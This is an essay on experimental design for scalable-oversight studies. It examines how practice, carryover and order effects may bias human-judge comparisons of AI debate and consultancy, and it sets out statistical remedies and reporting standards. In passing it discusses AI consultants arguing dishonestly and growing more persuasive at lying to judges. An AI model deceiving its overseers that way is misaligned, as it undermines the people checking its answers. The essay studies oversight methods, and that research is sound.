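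Judges might also have learned to guess better. They no longer saw the correct answers, but 83% of their verdicts in the main test were right, so they had a fairly reliable idea of which answers were correct. They could have noticed, for example, that wrong answers tend to repeat a striking word from the story's opening. Better guessing would also make debate's gain look smaller.

A score of 60% doesn't show that the judges had learned this. Michael and colleagues found that judges in New York rarely leaned far towards either answer before a debate began, but even a slight leaning can be right 60% of the time. The judges in the later study also had to pick a side, because the software did not accept 50%. With only 24 questions, a few easily guessed ones could raise the average by several points.

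After two months of reading transcripts, judges may have been bored or come to rely on expert arguments, and so put little effort into questions without a transcript. That would have lowered the unassisted score and made debate's gain look larger. Without arguments to read, judges were also more influenced by which answer came first. This could be a sign of careless guessing, although new judges without arguments might show the same pattern.

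Carelessness could lower judges' scores only so far, because random guessing would still give about 50%. If fresh and attentive judges would have scored 65% without help, debate's gain would be 23 points instead of 28. For there to be no gain, they would have had to score 88% without help. That seems unlikely, because most people had got these questions wrong even after a brief look at the story, although they were choosing from four answers rather than two.

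The late baseline could therefore have shifted debate's gain by several points in either direction, but it did not create the gain. The gain may well be smaller than 28 points for newcomers, because much of what judges learn, such as how to weigh one quotation against another, is useless without a transcript. If experience added eight points to accuracy with debate but only two to unassisted accuracy, newcomers would score 80% with debate and 58% without it, a gain of 22 points.

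The results with language models as judges are some reassurance, because these judges carried nothing over between questions. On the questions from the main test, they were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% unassisted. People's accuracy followed the same order, so that order can arise without any carryover. Debate's gain over the unassisted baseline was also 28 points for both groups, but this may be a coincidence, since people and models differed so much in consultancy.

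Khan and colleagues could have avoided most of this uncertainty by including unassisted questions in the rotation from the start. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports an experiment in which people both solved problems and graded solutions. The experiment used a Latin square for the problems and balanced the order of the two tasks, so that half the participants solved first and half graded first. Another option is to record what judges believe just before each debate, as Carro and colleagues did.

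### Signs of practice in the other experiments

If judges had improved quickly during November and December, they would probably have done worse in the trials than in the main test. Khan and colleagues pooled all 3,315 judgements from both and got results much like those of the main test alone. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% throughout, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both.

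This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the main test supplies 29% of the pooled judgements. If accuracy in the trials had been five points lower than in the main test, the pooled figure would be about 3.6 points below the main test's. The pool also excludes the two weeks of training and selection, when judges were probably learning fastest.

The experts also changed during this time. The first trial used GPT-4 without any selection of arguments. By the main test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the software kept the one that a second copy of the model rated most persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that, when language models were the judges, more persuasive experts raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Steady consultancy scores could therefore result from judges getting better at resisting consultants while the consultants got better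 at lying.

In debate, more practised judges and more persuasive debaters should both have raised accuracy, so the lack of a clear rise is better evidence that judges had stopped improving much. But shorter arguments could have hidden some improvement. Khan and colleagues introduced word limits partway through the trials, and 56% of the judges in their survey said longer debate arguments were easier to judge.

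The last experiment to start used weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, as the experts. Judges were less accurate in these debates than in any of the earlier ones with GPT-4. They had more experience by then, so general practice cannot explain the drop, and any benefit they still got from practice was too small to offset whatever had changed.

Khan and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the debaters, and take it as evidence that people, like model judges, find the truth more often when debaters are more persuasive. The order of the experiments makes this less certain, because tired judges or harder questions would also have lowered accuracy. Results were very similar for the two weaker models, even though model judges had rated them far apart. Claude 2.1 scored 79 and GPT-3.5 scored −60 on a scale like the one used for chess players, while the debaters in the main test scored 141.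 Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models find different arguments persuasive, but tiredness would also have affected the results for both models equally. They could have separated these explanations by putting weak and strong debaters into the same rotated experiment.

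## What do separate groups of judges gain, and what do they cost?

If each judge works under only one protocol, experience with another protocol can't affect that judge's results. Carro and colleagues went further and gave each person a single debate or consultancy. This removed carryover, but it meant that chance differences between the groups could affect the comparison of the two protocols.

### One judgement per person

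The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Participants had to choose between a true and a false statement. One question was whether, in the 1970s, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for exploratory research and then lost interest.

Participants chose a statement, then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or spent three rounds with one copy acting as a consultant, which they could question. Then they chose again. In a third condition, the debate was followed by a question on a related subtopic, and in two more, judges discussed the debate in groups. Rahman and colleagues' study of claims about COVID-19, on which this experiment builds, gave its judges both debate and consultancy.

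| Protocol | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 |

The gain with debate was significant (p = 0.028), while the small fall with consultancy was not (p = 1.0). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. But each test compares a group with its own earlier answers, not debate with consultancy. The only direct test of protocols they report for individual human judges compares the two versions of debate. Final accuracy differed by 0.8 points, with a confidence interval from −15.0 to +13.3, so even this test doesn't rule out a large difference.

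Even when two groups have the same true gain, one can easily show a significant gain and the other a non-significant change. Suppose one group gains ten points and another gains four, each with a standard error of 4.5 points. The ten-point gain is significant (p = 0.03) and the four-point gain is not (p = 0.37). But the difference between the two gains is six points with a standard error of 6.4, which is not significant (p = 0.35).

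The published figures allow three direct comparisons between debate and consultancy.

| What is compared | Debate's lead | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | −6 to 24 | 0.24 |
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 points | 2 to 36 | 0.03 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first answers | 12.2 points | −1 to 26 | 0.08 |

Comparing the changes favors debate, because its judges started ten points lower. If everyone had ignored the experts and tossed a coin for their final answer, the debate group would still have risen from 41% to about 50%, and the consultancy group would have fallen by a point. Comparing only the final scores favors consultancy, because it ignores the debate group's worse start. The adjusted figure estimates what would have happened if 46% of each group had started with the right answer, the share in the two groups combined. It is probably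 the fairest of the three, and it leaves debate's lead likely but unproven. Unlike Carro and colleagues' own p-values, these are not adjusted for the study's many other tests.

Debate's lead over consultancy seems to have come mainly from talking fewer judges out of correct answers. Of the judges who started with the right answer, 34 of 38 kept it after a debate, but only 23 of 41 kept it after a consultancy. A plausible reason is that nobody contradicts a dishonest consultant. Of the judges who started with the wrong answer, 19 of 54 (35%) corrected it after a debate and 16 of 39 (41%) after a consultancy.

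Chance could easily have produced the ten-point gap at the start (p = 0.19), but there are other possible causes. Carro and colleagues say they assigned subtopics at random, but they do not say this about protocols. They also adjusted pay as the study went on, and it averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, so the groups may have joined at different times. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* describes the traditional between-subject experiment as one in which the researcher places people in treatment and control simultaneously. When groups join at different times, a change in who signs up can look like an effect of the protocol.

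Carro and colleagues also kept only 507 of about 690 recruits. They dropped people who finished too quickly or failed an attention check given after the debate or consultancy. If one protocol bored people more than the other, it would have lost more judges, and the remaining groups would no longer be comparable despite random assignment.

### The number of judges in each group

When each judge makes one judgement, the number of judges needed in each group is:

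n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies under the two protocols, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong verdict. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of passing that threshold. For the New York University result of 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1924) / 0.01, which rounds up to 257 judgements per group.

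Even if the New York study's 154 debates and 96 consultancies had all been independent, a true ten-point lead would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of reaching statistical significance.

| Accuracy under the two protocols | Judges needed per group |
|---|---|
| 84% and 74% | 257 |
| 88% and 78% | 218 |
| 84% and 79% | 943 |
| 57.6% and 48.75% | 495 |

Halving the accuracy gap that a study is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of judges needed. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people across all five conditions, but they were planning for a much larger effect, equivalent to about 50% against 74% accuracy in a simple comparison of two groups. With 92 judges in one group and 80 in the other, their experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a ten-point difference in final accuracy.

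### Many judgements from a few judges

An experimenter can't reach 257 judgements by asking 13 people 20 questions each. A good judge will tend to be right on most of the 20 and a poor judge wrong on more of them, so each extra answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from someone new. If each judge answers *m* questions, the number of judgements needed is:

n × [1 + (m − 1) × r]

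In this formula, *r* is the share of the variance in single verdicts that comes from differences between judges. If judges' skill has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, *r* is about 0.06 at the New York accuracies. With 20 questions per judge, each group then needs about 555 judgements instead of 257, or 28 judges. Asking each judge more questions reduces the number of judges needed, but never below 16 per group, because a smaller group might happen to contain unusually good or bad judges.

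Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, collected many answers from very few people. They tested whether an unreliable chatbot could help people with specialised exam questions and with questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to read. A different group of five people worked on each task. Everyone answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then another 100 without it. Accuracy on the exam questions was 75.4% with the chatbot and 57.2% without it, and accuracy on the story questions was 76.8% with it and 48.6% without.

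Bowman and colleagues point out that because the unassisted questions came last, any learning would have made the chatbot look less useful. But boredom or reliance on the chatbot would have had the opposite effect. Learning was probably a small factor, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

Bowman and colleagues left one person per task out of the published figures because the experiment was meant to study people who knew less than the model. The people left out scored 84% and 89% without help. Including them would raise the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%, so the exclusions made the chatbot's benefit look larger than it would have been for all five participants.

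That left four people per task. If skill varied by ten points, 400 exam answers from four people would measure average human accuracy about as precisely as 79 answers from 79 people. The comparison between assisted and unassisted answers is more precise than this suggests, because the same four people gave both and their general skill cancels out. Differences in how much each person gained from the chatbot still make it less precise.

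### How much does reusing judges save?

The saving depends on how closely a judge's score under one protocol matches their score under the other. Let *v* be the variance of judges' scores under each protocol and ρ the correlation between the two scores. The variance of one judge's debate score minus their consultancy score is:

v + v − 2ρv = 2v(1 − ρ)

If *N* judges use both protocols, the variance of the average difference is 2v(1 − ρ)/N. With separate groups of *K* judges each, it is 2v/K. The two designs are equally precise when N = K(1 − ρ), but separate groups require 2K judges in total.

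If judges' scores under two protocols are uncorrelated, reusing the same judges halves the number of people needed but saves no judgements, because each person makes twice as many. A positive correlation reduces the number of people further and also reduces the number of judgements.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on this correlation. In the study, 194 online workers had 90 seconds to answer each question about a long story. One condition gave them only the story, a second added short excerpts chosen to support each answer, and a third added both the excerpts and a written argument for each answer. Workers did one condition at a time over three rounds, in a random and counterbalanced order, and never saw the same question in two conditions. The excerpts raised accuracy, but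 the arguments didn't raise it further.

Among workers who completed at least ten tasks in every condition, the correlation between their accuracy in different conditions was 0.30 for the story alone and the excerpts, 0.43 for the story alone and the arguments, and 0.15 for the excerpts and the arguments. These correlations are modest partly because a score based on a few dozen quick answers is noisy, so longer sessions would probably raise them.

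Suppose separate groups would need 28 judges each, with 20 questions per judge, and each judgement costs $10. The table compares the cost of the two designs without training and with training at $300 per judge.

| Design | Judges | Judgements | Cost without training | Cost with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 56 | 1,120 | $11,200 | $28,000 |
| Same judges, correlation 0.15 | 24 | 960 | $9,600 | $16,800 |
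| Same judges, correlation 0.43 | 16 | 640 | $6,400 | $11,200 |

For untrained crowd workers whose scores are weakly correlated, separate groups cost only a sixth more than reusing the same judges. The difference is much larger when every judge needs expensive training, although training for a single protocol might be shorter than it was for Khan and colleagues' recruits, who had to practise four.

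Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reused a much smaller group of judges but still didn't get precise results. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, they added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgement. They selected the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and had them work both with and without arguments, but they don't report the order of the two conditions. When judges had little incentive to abstain, they were right 72.8% of the time with the opening arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that was not significant. Selecting the best judges makes a small group more uniform, but the result then applies to people who were already good at the task.

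### When is some carryover worth accepting?

Reusing judges saves money but can bias the result, so an experimenter has to weigh that bias against the noise that comes from using separate groups. In the earlier worked example, the two carryover effects differed by four points, so a balanced experiment overstated debate's lead by two points.

Suppose 20 judges answer 40 questions each, their skill varies by ten points, and a judge who is better than average at one protocol is better by the same amount at the other. The standard error is about 2.9 points if all the judges use both protocols and about 5.3 points if ten use each. Even with the two-point bias, the balanced experiment would usually come closer to the truth. Separate groups would be more accurate only if the two carryover effects differed by more than about nine points.

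With 200 judges, the standard errors fall to 0.9 points for reused judges and 1.7 for separate groups, but the bias from reusing judges stays at two points. Separate groups then do better whenever the carryover effects differ by more than about three points, as they do in the example. Large studies therefore gain more from separate groups and have enough judges to form them. Reusing judges makes most sense in small studies, which are also the least able to detect carryover.

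XYZ Homework's *15.8 Within-Subjects*, a statistics textbook chapter, gives similar advice without the numbers. It says a between-subject design is probably better if doing one condition first greatly improves performance in the other, but not the reverse.

### Does a single protocol give a fairer test?

Researchers also disagree about which design measures the more useful quantity. Greenwald lists practice, sensitisation and carryover as the usual complaints against within-subject designs. Sensitisation means that other parts of the experiment make people notice a treatment more or respond to it more strongly. For instance, judges who have tried both protocols know what an opponent would add, and may become warier of a lone consultant.

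Whether that wariness is a fault depends on which overseers the result is meant to describe. Separate groups better represent overseers in an organisation that uses only consultancy, since those overseers will never have seen a debate. Khan and colleagues' judges are more like overseers in an organisation that moves its staff between protocols.

Reusing judges also helps when the experimenter wants their opinions as well as their verdicts. The New York judges could say which protocol felt harder because they had done both. Someone who has judged only one consultancy might rate its difficulty seven out of ten, but they have nothing to compare it with, and a debate judge's seven may mean something different.

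A more serious objection to Carro and colleagues' experiment is that we learn little about trained overseers from people who judge for one session. The participants read or questioned Claude for three rounds, with no practice and no feedback on earlier mistakes. Their accuracy after debate was 57.6%, compared with 84% and 88% in the two experiments with experienced judges. We can't attribute all of that difference to training, because the experienced judges also had different questions and debaters who could quote from a hidden text. But a beginner may well miss a weakness in an argument that an experienced judge would catch.

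This objection applies to short experiments, though, and experiments with separate groups don't have to be short. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments that randomly assigned each person to one form of help. In the shorter one, 192 people each answered four questions with a chatbot. Half first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. Final accuracy was 73% in that group and 69% in the other, and the planned test found no significant benefit from the arguments.

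In the longer experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban over several weeks. For each question, everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. At $17.50 a question, each person earned at least $840 for roughly 16 hours of research, so the judging cost about $89,000 in total.

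That spending produced a precise result. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, and the standard error of the difference was only about one point. It was that small partly because the judges' scores were unusually similar, with standard deviations of six and four points. People who follow the same adviser tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Ten people who worked without AI had a standard deviation of 12 points. If the assisted judges had varied that much, the standard error would have been about 2.3 points.

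Those ten people averaged 73%, but they were not randomly assigned, and the margin of error on their average is about nine points either way. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence about the suggestions than about whether seeing GPT-4's answer helped at all.

The experiment also shows why it helps to run the groups side by side. After the first 67 people finished, the researchers changed the instructions and added a bonus for correct answers. People with the suggestions did slightly worse in the first wave (72% against 74%, p = 0.027), but the difference was not significant in the second. Because each wave contained both groups, the new bonus could not by itself favour one of them. If everyone had switched from one kind of help to the other between waves, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the bonus from the effect of the help.

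### Combining the two designs

A researcher can assign each judge to only one protocol and still use the judge's own record to reduce noise, for example by having everyone answer some questions unassisted first. Adjusting for those scores multiplies the number of judges needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is here the correlation between a judge's unassisted and assisted scores. Parrish and colleagues found correlations of 0.30 and 0.43 between scores with the story alone and scores with the two kinds of help, which would mean 9% or 18% fewer judges. Reusing judges saves much more, but it risks carryover between debate and consultancy. The unassisted questions may give judges some practice, but both groups get the same amount.

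Experimenters can also use answers that judges give before any help, like those Carro and colleagues collected, to make the groups more alike from the start. Software could sort judges by whether their first answer was right, then assign protocols at random within each set. Carro and colleagues' debate and consultancy groups would then have begun with almost the same accuracy, and most of the disagreement between the three comparisons above would have disappeared. In a longer study, the experimenter could rank judges by their scores on a qualifying test, pair neighbours in the ranking, and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair gets debate.

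Another option is to separate only the protocols that are likely to affect each other. XYZ Homework describes experiments that vary one factor between people and another within each person. For example, half the judges could use debate and half consultancy, while every judge worked with both strong and weak language models as experts, in a shuffled order. The experimenter could then compare strong and weak experts within each judge, and no judge would carry habits from debate into consultancy. Habits learned with strong experts could still affect judgements of weak ones, so this design works best when the experimenter mainly wants to compare the protocols.

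An experimenter can also start with separate groups and have everyone switch protocols later. The first block then gives a comparison free of carryover from the other protocol, and the second shows how the same judges do under both. The first block has to be large enough to stand alone, which in the example above means 56 judges with 20 questions each. Researchers can sometimes make the same first-block comparison in older data, but few studies recruited enough judges for it. Experimenters should decide which comparison is the main one before collecting any data, or they may be tempted to pick whichever favours their hypothesis. The second block adds only judging time, since the judges are already recruited and mostly trained. If some of them leave before it starts, the first comparison is unaffected.

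## Can order effects be found and corrected once the data are in?

Once an experiment is over, researchers can look for order effects in the data, but with twenty or so judges they will usually find only very large ones. They can correct fairly well for steady improvement with practice. Carryover is much harder to correct, and a method that medical statisticians used for decades made matters worse.

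### Two simple checks

A good start is to plot accuracy against session number, with a separate line for each protocol and each order. If judges are learning general skills, every line should rise. If carryover is unequal, one protocol's scores will gain more than the other's from being used second. In the worked example, debate scores are ten points higher in the second period than in the first, while consultancy scores are six points higher.

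These plots are noisy. If ten judges answer five questions each, their average has a standard error of nearly six points, even before counting differences in skill. Dropouts can also make the plots misleading. If weak judges leave after ten sessions, the line rises even though nobody has improved. It helps to redraw the plot using only the judges who stayed to the end.

Researchers can also compare the first-period result with the full result. In the worked example, debate leads by six points in the first period and by eight overall. If 20 judges each answer 20 questions per protocol and their skill varies by ten points, the difference between the two leads has a standard error of more than five points, so a two-point discrepancy is almost uninformative. Ho and Min suggest a similar check, comparing the estimates from the two periods, but warn that the estimates can differ by chance or agree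 because two biases happen to cancel.

### A regression model with terms for order

Michael and colleagues' model of the New York data had terms for the protocol and the judge. A fuller model would be:

log-odds of a correct verdict = overall level + protocol + period + previous protocol + judge + question

| Term | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Protocol | The advantage of debate over consultancy for the same judge and question |
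| Period | Practice or fatigue that affects all protocols equally |
| Previous protocol | What judges carry over from the protocol they used before |
| Judge | Each judge's general skill, plus any extra skill with one protocol |
| Question | How easy the question is |

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Working in log-odds takes into account that a judge who is nearly always right has little room to improve. For example, an effect that raises one judge's accuracy from 74% to 80% would raise another's from 90% to only about 93%.

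The judge and question terms are usually random effects, meaning the model treats the judges as a sample from a larger population and pulls extreme estimates towards the average. A judge who gets three out of three right isn't estimated to be perfect. The question term works best when each question appears under several protocols, as in Khan and colleagues' rotation. In New York, each question had only about 1.5 sessions per human protocol, so it would be hard to tell an easy question from a good debate.

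When an experiment runs for months or mixes its protocols, researchers can replace the period in their analysis with the number of sessions the judge has completed. They can also replace the previous protocol with separate counts of the judge's earlier debates and consultancies, because a habit may take many sessions to form.

A two-period experiment with two orders yields only four averages, one for each order in each period, which is too few to estimate all these terms. Estimating the overall level, the protocol effect and the period effect uses up three of them. The one remaining piece of information could reflect unequal carryover, better judges in one of the groups, or a protocol advantage that changes with time. Vegas, Apa and Juristo point out in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* that such a design can't separate these explanations. In the second period, the current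 protocol also determines the previous one, since everyone judging debates has just judged consultancy.

If researchers add the previous-protocol term anyway, the estimated protocol effect is essentially a comparison of the protocols in the first period alone. In the worked example, this would remove the two-point bias, but with 20 judges it would double the standard error from about three points to six.

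### The two-stage method and why it failed

In what medical researchers call a crossover trial, people receive the treatments in different orders. In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed a way to decide whether to use the data from the second period of such a trial. To apply his method to judges, a researcher first averages each judge's debate and consultancy scores and compares these averages between the two order groups. Both groups have used both protocols, so their averages should differ only because of unequal carryover or chance. If the difference is significant, the researcher drops the second period and compares the groups on their first-period scores alone. Otherwise, the researcher uses all the data.

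Researchers usually set the threshold for the carryover test at 10% instead of 5% because they knew the test had low power. The method became standard, and Senn (2020) recalls in *Testing Times* that when he joined a drug company in 1987, its software ran the whole procedure automatically.

In 1989, Peter Freeman showed that the first stage can bias the second. Suppose that debate and consultancy are equally good and there is no carryover, but by chance most of the best judges start with debate. That group has the higher average over both periods, so the carryover test may come out significant. The researcher then drops the second period, in which the same strong judges raised the consultancy score. This leaves a comparison between strong judges using debate and weaker judges using consultancy. Analyzing both periods would have avoided this bias, because it compares each judge with themselves.

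Senn simulated 1,000 trials of 24 patients each, with no carryover and no difference between the treatments.

| Analysis | Trials with a false positive |
|---|---|
| Full crossover comparison, always | 50 |
| First-period comparison, always | 53 |
| Two-stage method | 91 |

The two-stage method produced nearly twice the 50 or so false positives expected at a 5% threshold. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the first-period comparison then showed a treatment difference that didn't exist. So when the method led researchers to drop data, its error rate was nearly 50%.

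The two tests agree so often because both use the first-period data. If ρ is the correlation between a person's results in the two periods, the correlation between the two test statistics is √((1 + ρ)/2). Senn set ρ at 0.7, which gives 0.92. If ρ were only 0.3 for judges' scores, the correlation between the test statistics would still be 0.81.

A non-significant carryover test is only weak evidence that there is no carryover. With the 20 judges above, the four-point difference between the carryover effects would produce a significant result about 12% of the time, barely more than the 10% we would expect with no carryover. Even with 200 judges, it would do so only about a third of the time. The test has little power because it compares different people, whose skill varies.

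A significant carryover test is also hard to interpret. Vegas and colleagues cite a review of 324 crossover trials that tested two outcomes for carryover at the 10% level. The tests were significant in 37 trials for one outcome and 34 for the other, close to the 32 that chance alone would produce. Carryover may be more common among judges than among patients, because learning often persists, while the effects of most drugs wear off.

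Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, reports that researchers were still using the two-stage method more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. Freeman preferred a Bayesian analysis by Andy Grieve, which combines the data with prior assumptions about carryover. In a comment on Senn's 2020 article, Grieve has since written that his analysis is flawed because it treats carryover and the treatment effect as unrelated, although carryover is very unlikely to be the larger of the two. Assuming that carryover is the smaller effect is reasonable for leftover drug but not for judges, because two protocols could be equally accurate and still teach judges very different things.

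Senn concludes in *The controversy over the AB/BA design* that an adequate washout is the only defence against carryover. That defence is weak for judges, who may remember a useful trick for months.

Even when some carryover is suspected, comparing protocols over both periods can be better than using only the first. *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial* gives a rule for carryover that shrinks the measured effect. The comparison using both periods is still more likely to detect the effect if carryover is less than 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)) times the effect, where ρ is the correlation between judges' scores. Parrish and colleagues found correlations of 0.15 and 0.43, which give limits of 70% and 93% of the effect. The rule doesn't help when carryover exaggerates the effect, because using both periods may then detect a difference that isn't there.

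### How well do researchers analyse and report crossovers?

Software engineering is a useful comparison because its experiments also test methods on small groups of people who learn as they go. Vegas and colleagues searched 930 papers published from 2012 to 2014 and examined 38 that reported crossover experiments. In only 21 of the 38 did the analysis account for repeated measurements of the same person, and in none did it account for carryover. Two papers mentioned carryover but confused it with general learning or fatigue.

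Vegas and colleagues published guidelines for crossover experiments in software engineering. A follow-up by Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, examined 67 experiments from papers that cited the guidelines. The median experiment had 21 participants. Frattini and colleagues checked how researchers handled four problems in each experiment: practice or fatigue, an especially favourable order, differences between people, and carryover. They judged that researchers had dealt properly with 29.5% of these problems and ignored 47.0%. Only two experiments included carryover in the statistical model, and none followed the guidelines in full. Researchers who had never read the guidelines probably did worse.

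The figure for carryover is less worrying than it looks, because medical guidance does not recommend testing for carryover, and adding it to the model of a two-period experiment removes most of the benefit of using the same people in both periods. It is more worrying that 29 of the 67 experiments didn't mention carryover.

The medical guidance comes from CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist that many journals require. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) adapted it for crossover trials in *CONSORT 2010 statement*. They ask authors to explain why they chose a crossover, describe the periods and any washout, and justify the assumption that carryover is negligible. Authors should also report how many people started, finished and dropped out in each order and period. If they tested for carryover and dropped the second period as a result, they should report that too.

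Dwan and colleagues also recommend giving the results for each treatment in each period. For the worked example, this would mean publishing debate scores of 80% and 90% and consultancy scores of 74% and 80%. A reader can calculate the full comparison, the first-period comparison and the second-period gap from these four numbers. If a paper reports only the averages of 85% and 77%, a reader can calculate only the full comparison.

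### What could a reanalysis of the debate studies show?

A reanalysis of the New York study would need the date or position of every session, but the published timeline gives only the month in which each protocol began. Michael and colleagues have deposited the data in New York University's archive, but the catalogue entry doesn't list the file's contents. If the file includes the date of each session, researchers could number every participant's sessions as judge and as expert, and add those counts to the published model.

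The published estimate puts consultancy 0.7 log-odds below debate, with a p-value of 0.049, which implies a standard error of about 0.36. If the correlation between a judge's experience and the use of consultancy were 0.6, adding experience to the model would raise the standard error to about 0.44. Even if the estimate stayed at 0.7, the p-value would rise to about 0.11. Losing significance would therefore not show that order had caused debate's lead. Checking whether the estimate changed would be more informative.

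Researchers could also compare debates and consultancies from June onwards, when both protocols were in use. They could look for improvement from the first half of the debates to the second, but the difference would have a standard error of about six points, so even an eight-point rise could be due to chance.

Everyone who began in the spring encountered debate before consultancy, so no analysis can show how they would have judged consultancies as newcomers. Some participants joined during the summer, and anyone who started after June may have encountered both protocols at about the same time. They would provide the closest thing to a first-period comparison, but there were probably only a few of them. Researchers could also check whether judges with more debate experience did better in consultancies, but that experience was not randomly assigned, and the keenest judges may have done the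 most debates.

Khan and colleagues published the starting date of each experiment, but a reanalysis would need the shuffled list of questions that each judge received. Researchers could then compare consultancies that came straight after a debate with those that came after another consultancy. There would be roughly 240 of each, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 11 points. The comparison would reveal only effects that fade within a question or two, because every judge had used both protocols many times before.

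No statistical model can correct Khan and colleagues' unassisted baseline for order, because every judge did it after starting the main test. The effect of assistance therefore can't be separated from the effect of judging earlier or later. Bowman and colleagues' chatbot experiment has the same problem, since every participant did the part without the chatbot last.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also has public data, and its judges used both debate and consultancy. If the files show which protocol each judge used first, researchers could run both simple checks and fit the regression model. The study is worth checking because debate's lead was 4 to 10% across claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and a modest order effect could explain the lower end of that range.

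### How much carryover would erase a gap?

When researchers can't settle the question from the records, they can still calculate how large an order effect would have to be to produce the whole result. That size depends on how they arranged the protocols. In the table, G is debate's measured lead in percentage points.

| Arrangement | What would erase debate's lead |
|---|---|
| Blocks, half the judges in each order | Consultancy helps later debates by 2G points more than debate helps later consultancies |
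| Protocols mixed from question to question | The same difference, but of about G points |
| Debate always first | Practice and carryover together lower consultancy by G points |
| Consultancy always first | Practice and carryover together raise debate by G points |

The figure for mixed protocols assumes that carryover builds up quickly and lasts for the rest of the test. If it fades after a few questions, the difference would have to be larger.

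Applying the same calculation to the lower end of the confidence interval shows how much carryover would make the result compatible with no difference. In the balanced version of the worked example, the measured lead is eight points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 14. A 16-point difference between the carryover effects would reduce the estimate to zero, but a difference of only about four points would bring the lower end of the interval to zero.

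Khan and colleagues mixed their protocols, so order effects would have to favour debate by about ten points to erase its ten-point lead. If we treat their judgements as independent, about five points would bring the lower end of the confidence interval to zero. In the New York study, the interval starts at about zero, so almost any order effect in debate's favour would leave the result short of statistical significance.

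### What should an oversight paper report about order?

- The order in which each judge used the protocols, how the researchers assigned it, and how many judges took each order.
- The dates on which each protocol started and finished, and the length of any breaks.
- Each judge's earlier experience with every protocol, including training, pilots and sessions as an expert, and whether judges saw the correct answers.
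- The number of judges who left or whom the researchers excluded, for each order and period.
- Accuracy and the number of judgements for each protocol in each period, separately for each order.
- The main comparison, chosen before data collection, with the first-period comparison and its confidence interval beside it.
- The correlation between judges' scores under different protocols, which helps others plan their experiments.
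- The size of order effect that would erase the main result.
- A public file with one row per judgement, giving an anonymous judge code, the date, the session number, the protocol, the question and the verdict.
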